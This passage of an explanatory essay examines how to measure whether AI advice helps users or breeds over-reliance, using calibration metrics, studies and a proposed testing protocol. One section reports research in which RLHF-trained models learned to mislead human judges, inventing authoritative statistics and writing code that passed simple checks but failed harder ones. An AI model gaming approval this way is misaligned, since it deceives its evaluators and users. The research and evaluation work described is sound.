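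Some of Ren's figures are inconsistent, though. With ChatGPT alone, the AI was wrong on 33.7 per cent of the tasks, and students accepted that wrong advice 62.4 per cent of the time, so they shared the AI's wrong answer on about 21 per cent of all tasks. They could have rejected the AI's advice and been right on at most the remaining 12.7 per cent. Since they got 72.4 per cent right overall, they must have agreed with the AI on at least 59.7 per cent of tasks where it was right. Their final answers should therefore have matched the AI's advice on at least 81 per cent of tasks, but Ren reports only 59 per cent. The reflection group's figures are inconsistent in the same way. At least one of the published figures must be wrong or follow a different definition, so the size of the reflection effect needs confirmation.

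### Advice that the AI sometimes withholds

An AI assistant can also withhold advice on some questions. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* reports an experiment in which 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or paying off debts. One group received AI advice on every decision, while the other received none on two of the first six, chosen at random. Both groups received advice on the last two decisions, where the researchers measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation.

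The results depended on how people rated their own financial skills. The researchers treated the 30 per cent who rated themselves highest as "perceived experts", whatever their actual ability.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived experts who accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others who accepted the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Mental burden, perceived experts (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
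| Mental burden, others (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The fall among the other participants was too small to distinguish from chance. Among the perceived experts, withholding advice seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance. When their own first answer was poor, perceived experts who always received advice accepted the AI's suggestion 57 per cent of the time early on and 41 per cent later. Those whose AI sometimes withheld advice accepted it 61 per cent of the time before the AI first withheld it and 67 per cent afterwards.

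The burden ratings are some of the few data, though indirect, on whether a way of presenting advice makes deciding feel easier. Less advice made the work feel lighter for people who thought they knew the subject, possibly because they had fewer recommendations to reconcile with their own views. But when one AI gave no advice, the other recommended a second, equally sound option, which often meant disagreeing with a good choice, so some of the relief may have come from facing less disagreement. The researchers estimated that lower burden accounted for only about 2 percentage points of the extra acceptance.

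Participants rated their confidence only before seeing any advice, so the experiment can't show whether withholding advice lowered their final confidence or made it better match whether they were correct. All the advice was also sound, so accepting more of it could only help, but the perceived experts might have accepted more bad advice as well.

In a real product, it matters a good deal when the AI withholds advice. In the earlier worked example, which used invented figures, average confidence was 50 without advice, 72 with correct advice and 65 with wrong advice, and accuracy was 55, 85 and 35 per cent respectively. Suppose an AI that would be right on half of 100 questions withholds its advice on 40 of them.

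| | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Always advises | 68.5 | 60% |
| Withholds advice on 40 questions at random | 61.1 | 58% |
| Withholds advice on 40 questions, 35 of which it would get wrong | 62.2 | 65.5% |

Withholding some of the AI's advice lowers users' average confidence by 6 or 7 points, whether the advice is withheld at random or the AI withholds mainly its mistakes. Random withholding removes both good and bad advice, so users become less confident but no more accurate. When the AI withholds mainly its mistakes, users lose confidence mostly on the questions where the advice would have misled them, and their accuracy rises.

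The calculation assumes that people working alone are as accurate on the questions where advice is withheld as on the others. If the questions the AI gets wrong are also hard for people, the gain in accuracy will be smaller. Users may also become more confident in the remaining advice, because they may assume the AI answers only when it is likely to be right. This added confidence is reasonable only if the AI can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

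## Judging helpfulness and over-reliance

Users' reports that an assistant made them more confident or made a decision easier don't show that it helped, even though asking users is the simplest way to assess helpfulness. Wrong answers can also make people feel surer, and perhaps make a decision feel easier.

A developer may learn little about whether an assistant's answers are right from users' reports that it made them more confident. Suppose an assistant answers 770 of 1,000 questions correctly, and users report more confidence after 80 per cent of right answers and 75 per cent of wrong ones. That gives 616 favorable reports about right answers and about 172 about wrong ones. A favorable report therefore raises the probability that an answer was right only from 77 to 78 per cent. If users had reported more confidence after only 40 per cent of wrong answers, it would have raised the probability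 to 87 per cent.

### Whether ratings separate right answers from wrong ones

The usefulness of a rating therefore depends on the gap between the ratings people give to right and wrong answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) uses two measures of this kind:

Rating discrimination = average rating of right moves − average rating of wrong moves

Action discrimination = share of right moves accepted − share of wrong moves accepted

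People don't always act on their ratings of AI advice. In one experiment, 210 people judged an AI partner's moves under five conditions. The average rating of how likely a move was to be correct was 77.6 out of 100 in one condition and 67.3 in another, yet people accepted correct moves about equally often in both (79.0 and 78.6 per cent).

Some users do rate correct advice as more useful than incorrect advice. In their review of clinical studies, Jackson and colleagues cite two in which clinicians did so, perhaps because they know the subject well. In the logic puzzles described earlier, though, people's usefulness ratings depended mostly on the simulated AI's stated confidence.

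People can also give informative ratings if they can test the advice. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) reports a study of an AI tutor in which students could rate its feedback after a failed submission. The top rating meant "helpful, all fixed", and the next meant that the feedback had helped but not fixed everything. A student who has tried the advice can choose between these ratings from experience. But students rated the feedback on only about 38 per cent of the sampled submissions, and the researchers don't claim that the ratings reflect learning.

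High ratings may even be a bad sign for learning. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (2026) argues that students mistake fluency for understanding, so they rate a tutor highly for removing the struggle that would have taught them something. The argument is based on older research on learning, not a test of AI tutors, but it gives developers a reason to measure learning separately from ratings.

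### Training a model on approval

The problem gets worse when developers use people's judgments to train the model as well as to assess it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to predict which answers people will approve of, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this training affects the people judging the answers.

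The researchers recruited 35 people to judge answers to questions about long passages, and 10 engineering and computer science students to judge short programs. The judges saw output from models before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. For the passages, the researchers tried two kinds of RLHF, one based on judgments of similar answers and one on general preferences from a public chatbot-comparison site.

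| | Passages, specific training | Passages, general training | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Judges' error rate, before and after | 42.9% / 58.5% | 40.8% / 48.2% | 31.3% / 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0% / 65.1% | 46.7% / 70.2% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved, but a developer who looked only at approval would have seen progress in all three cases. The last row holds correctness constant, because it covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

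The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers. They invented authoritative-sounding statistics and wrote programs that passed the judges' simple tests but failed harder ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded actual correctness instead of a stand-in for human approval, the models misled people far less often.

These models were small by current standards, and the judges had three minutes for a passage of about 5,000 tokens, or several thousand words. They couldn't have read it all in that time, so the figures probably overstate how easily a careful reader would be misled, though ordinary users who click a thumbs-up button rarely read carefully.

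*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) later tested giving raters an AI assistant as they judged whether sentences were factually accurate. Raters were more accurate when they saw evidence the assistant had selected, but adding its reasoning, verdict or confidence brought no statistically reliable gain over the baseline. The researchers suggest that these additions may help when the AI is right and mislead when it is wrong. If so, an assistant can help or mislead raters in much the same way as AI advice affects the users whose experience the ratings are supposed to capture.

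### Three measures of confidence

If favorable ratings aren't enough, an evaluation has to compare people's confidence with the accuracy of their answers. The simplest way is to subtract accuracy from average confidence, but then too much confidence in one answer can cancel out too little in another.

The *Brier score* avoids this by scoring each answer separately. It is the average, over all the answers, of the squared difference between the confidence (from 0 to 1) and the outcome (1 if the answer was right, 0 if it was wrong). A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1.

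A woman answers two questions, the first correctly and the second incorrectly. If she was 90 per cent sure of the first and 10 per cent sure of the second, her score is:

[(1 − 0.9)² + (0 − 0.1)²] ÷ 2 = 0.01

If she had the two confidence ratings the wrong way round, it would be:

[(1 − 0.1)² + (0 − 0.9)²] ÷ 2 = 0.81

Her average confidence is 50 per cent in both cases, and so is her accuracy.

The Brier score's weakness is that it mixes confidence with accuracy. Suppose a user is 80 per cent sure of every answer. With a poor assistant, the user gets half the answers right and scores 0.34. With a better one, the user gets 80 per cent right and the score improves to 0.16, even though the user is no better at telling which answers are wrong.

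Researchers can measure that ability separately with the *area under the curve*, or AUC. The AUC is the probability that a person was surer of a randomly chosen right answer than of a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means they were surer of every right answer than of any wrong one. The AUC does not depend on the overall level of confidence, so someone who is 99 per cent sure of their right answers and 98 per cent sure of their wrong ones scores 1.

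The table applies all three measures to people who got the first of two questions right and the second wrong.

| Confidence in the right answer | Confidence in the wrong answer | Average confidence minus accuracy | Brier score | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 90% | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| 99% | 98% | +48.5 points | 0.48 | 1 |

An evaluation needs all three. Evaluators should be cautious about comparing AUCs between people with and without advice, because the AUC is calculated by dividing answers into right and wrong, and advice changes which answers are right.

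None of these measures works if people have a reason to misstate their confidence. The Brier score, where lower is better, is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that people get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks they have a 60 per cent chance of being right expects a score of 0.24 if they say 60 per cent and 0.40 if they claim to be certain.

For the program-judging task, Wen and colleagues instead paid a bonus of $9 for a correct judgment made with complete certainty and $1 for an incorrect one. Judgments made with 75 per cent confidence earned $4 if correct and $2 if incorrect, and anyone who reported 50 per cent confidence got $2. A judge with a 60 per cent chance of being right would therefore expect $5.80 from claiming certainty and $3.20 from claiming 75 per cent. Even someone guessing at random would earn the most on average by claiming certainty.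 The researchers wanted to discourage noncommittal answers, and they warn readers not to treat the ratings as true probabilities.

### ChatGPT and the law school questions

The best-known figures on overestimation with AI come from *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024). In its first experiment, 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from law school admission tests beside a ChatGPT window running GPT-4o, and had to send it at least one message per problem. Afterwards they thought they had solved 16.5 problems on average, but they had solved 13.0.

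Fernandes and colleagues compared these people with 3,543 participants in an older study, who had solved 9.5 of the same problems on average without AI. The gain of about 3.5 problems is plausible, but the two groups took part at different times. The older study also can't show what the ChatGPT users would have believed about their scores without ChatGPT.

The second experiment had its own group without AI. Both groups could expect a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

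| | Without AI | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 9.7 | 13.3 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 13.6 | 17.1 |
| Overestimate | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Confidence in right answers (0 to 100) | 77.6 | 86.0 |
| Confidence in wrong answers | 73.0 | 82.6 |
| AUC | 0.61 | 0.62 |

People with ChatGPT and people without it both overestimated their scores by almost four problems. ChatGPT raised estimated and actual scores by about the same amount. Dolan (2025), in *Users of generative AI struggle to accurately assess their own competence*, a news report on the published study, describes AI as distorting people's ability to judge their performance. The second experiment doesn't support that claim for the average overestimate, but it does suggest that AI changed who overestimated themselves most.

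If anything, the confidence ratings suggest that people were less overconfident with ChatGPT. Weighting the ratings by the shares of right and wrong answers gives an average confidence of about 85 with ChatGPT and 75 without it, compared with accuracies of 67 and 49 per cent. Overconfidence was about 18 points with ChatGPT and 27 without. These estimates are approximate, partly because the slider ran from "unsure" to "certain" rather than from 0 to 100 per cent likely. The AUCs are nearly identical, so people with ChatGPT were about as poor at spotting their own mistakes as people without it.

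The comparison is still flawed because the researchers dropped 43 of the 250 people in the group without AI but only 5 of the 250 in the group with it, mostly for finishing too quickly. Removing more hasty people from the group without AI may have made that group look better than it was.

Even a perfect comparison of these two groups couldn't separate the effect of having AI advice from the effect of its accuracy. GPT-4o solved about 68 per cent of the problems by itself, and people were not randomly assigned to see its mistakes. The 10-point rise in confidence could therefore come equally from right and wrong advice, or almost entirely from right advice.

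The first experiment also shows why it is risky to rely on people's estimates of how much an assistant helped. Participants thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without ChatGPT, so they credited it with adding 4.9, but it added about 3.5 compared with the older sample. They may also have overestimated ChatGPT's own ability, since they thought it would solve nearly 18 problems alone and it actually averaged 13.65. However, a few people must have entered impossible numbers above 20, which inflated the average estimate.

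Participants who used ChatGPT gave logical reasoning an average difficulty of 5.4 before the task and rated the problems at 5.7 afterwards, so they didn't report that the work had been easy. The two questions differ slightly, and the experiment has no comparable ratings from people without AI, so these figures provide little evidence about whether ChatGPT made the problems feel easier.

HIIT's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, an announcement from a Finnish research institute that helped publicize the work, reports that most people sent ChatGPT only one message per question. They often pasted in the problem and took the answer. People who do this have the same error rate as the system, and that rate has changed. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, reports that a newer model answered every question correctly on an official version of the same admission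 test. If users copied all 20 answers from such a model and still guessed that they had solved 17, they would underestimate their scores. A calibration result therefore applies only to the system people used, and developers have to measure calibration again when they replace that system.

### Counting only the errors that advice adds

Measuring over-reliance also requires a comparison group. Suppose 50 per cent of people choose a wrong option when an AI recommends it. The traditional definition counts all of these people as over-relying. But if 30 per cent choose the same option without advice, many of the people counted as over-relying would have made the mistake anyway.

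The advice accounts for the other 20 percentage points. Only 70 per cent of people could have been led into this error, since the remaining 30 per cent were already going to make it. So the advice misled 20 out of 70, or 29 per cent. In general, if *u* is the share who choose the wrong option unaided and *w* is the share who choose it when the AI recommends it:

Net over-reliance = (w − u) ÷ (1 − u)

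This is a minimum. If the AI's recommendation also led 5 of the 30 people leaning towards the wrong option to abandon it, then 25 others must have adopted it to bring the total to 50. The advice would then have misled 25 out of 70, or 36 per cent.

Measuring over-reliance on wrong advice requires knowing how many people in the unaided group gave that same wrong answer, rather than how many gave any wrong answer. Hardly anyone would guess unaided that Asenath's pet is a capuchin monkey, so almost everyone who gives that answer after seeing it has over-relied. Many people would name Sydney as the capital of Australia without help, so some who give that answer after seeing it would have made the same mistake anyway.

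Suresh and colleagues' three-way comparison of animal and crowd pictures contains enough information to apply the formula. Each question had only two options, so it is always clear which one was wrong.

| | Animals | Crowds |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option without advice | 42.0% | 28.6% |
| Chose it when the AI recommended it | 78.1% | 64.6% |
| Errors that the advice added | 36.1 points | 36.0 points |
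| Net over-reliance | 62% | 50% |
| Share of unaided errors that correct advice fixed | 77% | 65% |

Wrong advice added the same number of errors in both tasks, but fewer people would have been right about the animals without advice, so it misled a larger share of them. The last row shows the share of people who would have been wrong without advice but were right after correct advice. In both tasks, this share was about 15 percentage points higher than the share misled by wrong advice. People could therefore tell good advice from bad, but not very well.

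An evaluation should always include the last row, since users can eliminate over-reliance by ignoring the assistant. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) showed how easily this trade-off arises. In the study, 400 people answered two difficult law school logic questions and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered first, then saw right or wrong advice chosen at random from GPT-4o's responses. One group saw the advice unaltered. The others saw it with a disclaimer, with words the model was uncertain about highlighted, or with the direct answer replaced by guidance that left people to work it out.

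The changes could reduce over-reliance, but mostly by making people follow less advice of any kind. Only the disclaimer helped people follow right advice and reject wrong advice, and only on the logic questions. The version without a direct answer made people better at trusting their own correct judgments, but it took considerably longer to use. Several of these changes could seem successful if judged only by how many wrong answers people copied.

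Bo and colleagues also found that confidence sometimes rose more after people had wrongly followed or rejected the advice. That comparison groups people by a decision they made after seeing the advice, so it can't establish that the advice caused the extra confidence. A company can still use it to identify which users to worry about. More recent work continues to report responses to both correct and incorrect advice. In a study of 80 people answering law school questions, Cohen and colleagues plotted agreement with the AI's correct answers against recovery from its incorrect ones.

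### A protocol for testing an assistant

A developer, hospital or regulator could combine these measures in one experiment on an assistant whose answers can be checked.

1. Collect questions that people really ask the assistant, and have experts settle the answers before the experiment starts. Run the assistant on all of them to find its error rate.

2. Prepare one correct and one wrong response for each question, similar in length and tone. The wrong responses should be mistakes the assistant has actually made, which testers can find by asking it the same question several times. An absurd mistake would be too easy to reject, and one that researchers had polished to deceive people would be too hard.

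3. Randomly assign people to get no advice, correct advice or wrong advice. Show the advice the way the product does. If the product displays it unasked, don't ask for a first answer, because answering first can protect people from bad advice.

4. Add a group with sham advice if the task allows it. These people might see a badge claiming that an AI is helping, or a recommendation drawn at random from the options, which would measure the effect of having something to follow, whatever it is.

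5. Give everyone an "I don't know" button. After each answer, ask everyone the same two questions in the same words: how likely their answer is to be right, and how hard it was to decide just now. Neither question should mention the AI. Questions about trust or usefulness can wait until the end.

6. Leave the confidence question out for a randomly chosen quarter of each group, to check whether the question itself changes how often people decline to answer, as the film experiments suggested.

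7. Analyze everyone in the group to which chance assigned them, including people who ignored the advice. Apply any rule for removing careless participants before they learn which group they are in. That would have prevented the lopsided exclusions in the second law school experiment.

8. Weight the results for correct and wrong advice by the assistant's real error rate, so that an experiment in which half the advice is wrong can describe a product that is wrong one time in ten.

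9. Report accuracy, confidence and difficulty separately, and never add them up into one helpfulness score.

The results might look like this for an invented assistant that is wrong 10 per cent of the time:

| | No advice | Correct advice | Wrong advice | In normal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 90% | 40% | 85% |
| Said "I don't know" | 10% | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Chose the AI's wrong option | 25% | – | 50% | – |
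| Confidence (0 to 100) | 55 | 75 | 70 | 74.5 |
| Difficulty (1 to 7) | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

This assistant is worth having because it raises accuracy by 25 points. It also raises confidence by 19.5 points, but confidence rises by 15 points even among people who see a wrong answer. Wrong advice misleads a third of the people who would otherwise have avoided the error (25 out of 75), and hardly any of them say they don't know. A hospital might accept the assistant for routine questions and require a second opinion where a mistake would be dangerous, but it couldn't reach that decision from the last two rows alone.

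Few studies collect all the data needed to judge helpfulness and over-reliance. In the review by Jackson and colleagues, only five of the 45 clinical studies measured clinicians' attitudes, actions and performance together.

### What the protocol costs

An experiment needs many participants to detect a small difference in confidence. In a preliminary test by Jones and colleagues, 90 students answered the reasoning questions without advice, and their confidence averaged 64 with a standard deviation of about 26 points. With that much variation and one rating per person, an experiment needs roughly 415 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point difference, or about 105 in each group for a 10-point difference. Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but the early advice may then affect how they treat the later advice.

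Typical mistakes can also be hard to find. A very reliable assistant makes few of them, and they may occur on unusual questions where it never gives a right answer for comparison. Testers could use mistakes from an older model, as long as they say so, but people may find those mistakes easier to spot.

Deliberately giving people wrong advice also raises an ethical problem. Jones and colleagues told their participants in advance that the study involved some deception and promised a full explanation at the end. Evaluators should do at least that, and should give participants the right answers before they leave. If they pay for accuracy, participants who happened to get bad advice shouldn't earn less because of it. Fernandes and colleagues avoided a similar unfairness by paying everyone the full bonus, however well they had estimated their scores.

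Telling participants that some of the advice is wrong would be more honest, but people who expect mistakes may look for them. One compromise is to show everyone the product's own warning, so that the experiment measures how people behave with the warning they would normally see.

Researchers can't justify knowingly giving wrong advice to a real patient's doctor, even if they explain it afterwards. Clinical researchers mostly use invented cases or simulations, and only two of the 45 studies in the review were done in ordinary clinical practice. People may take more care when a real patient's health depends on them, so a simulation can exaggerate over-reliance. For real decisions, researchers can randomize whether people see the assistant's normal advice, with the usual safeguards in place. This measures the effect of the product as it is, but it can't separate the effect of seeing advice from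 the effect of the advice being right or wrong.

### Choices with no answer key

Someone might object that this misses the point of advice. A woman who has lain awake for a week over two job offers wants to stop worrying. If an assistant leaves her sure of her choice and able to sleep, it has helped her, and there is no correct answer that could show otherwise. Many questions people ask chatbots are like hers.

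The objection is right about ease. A person can toss a coin to choose between two good jobs and be glad that the decision is over, without thinking the toss showed which job was better. Confidence is different because it includes a belief about the choice. If the woman learned that the assistant would have made her just as sure of the other job, she might still be glad to have decided, but she would probably feel less certain that she had decided well. A benefit that would disappear if she understood its source is a poor goal for a developer.

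It is also unclear whether the benefit lasts. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group chatted about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, including even 62 per cent of those with the most severe problems. Yet the advice temporarily lowered well-being, and there was no lasting difference from the control group.

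The control group also talked to an AI, and 59.5 per cent of its members reported following advice from the conversation. If any friendly chat with an AI improves well-being, the trial would not detect that benefit, because both groups would have received it. Two or three weeks may also be too short to tell whether changing careers was a good idea. Luettgau and colleagues measured well-being, not whether the advice made people surer or the decisions easier, so their result doesn't prove that confidence and ease are worthless. It does show that people's readiness to act on personal advice is weak evidence that the advice did them good.

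How well the advice fits the person may matter more than whether they follow it. People whose AI had access to their personal details followed its advice slightly more often than people whose AI did not (77.7 compared with 73.6 per cent), and they reported higher well-being.

Researchers can adapt the protocol to choices like these by replacing right and wrong advice with opposite recommendations. For example, they could describe two job offers and randomly assign people to get no advice, a recommendation for the first job, or a recommendation for the second. Suppose half the people choose the first job without advice, 65 per cent when the AI recommends it, and 35 per cent when the AI recommends the second. If confidence rises by 15 points under both recommendations, the assistant has made people surer of whichever job it recommended. If only one recommendation raises confidence, people are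 probably weighing the advice against what they want.

For ethical reasons, these should be invented offers, or at least low-stakes choices. With real decisions, researchers can still ask people with and without advice how sure they feel on the day, and months later whether they would choose the same way. In the small investing study by Reicherts and colleagues, about twice as many people felt confident after an AI recommended funds as were satisfied once they saw the results. A developer who asked only about confidence would have thought the assistant was a success.
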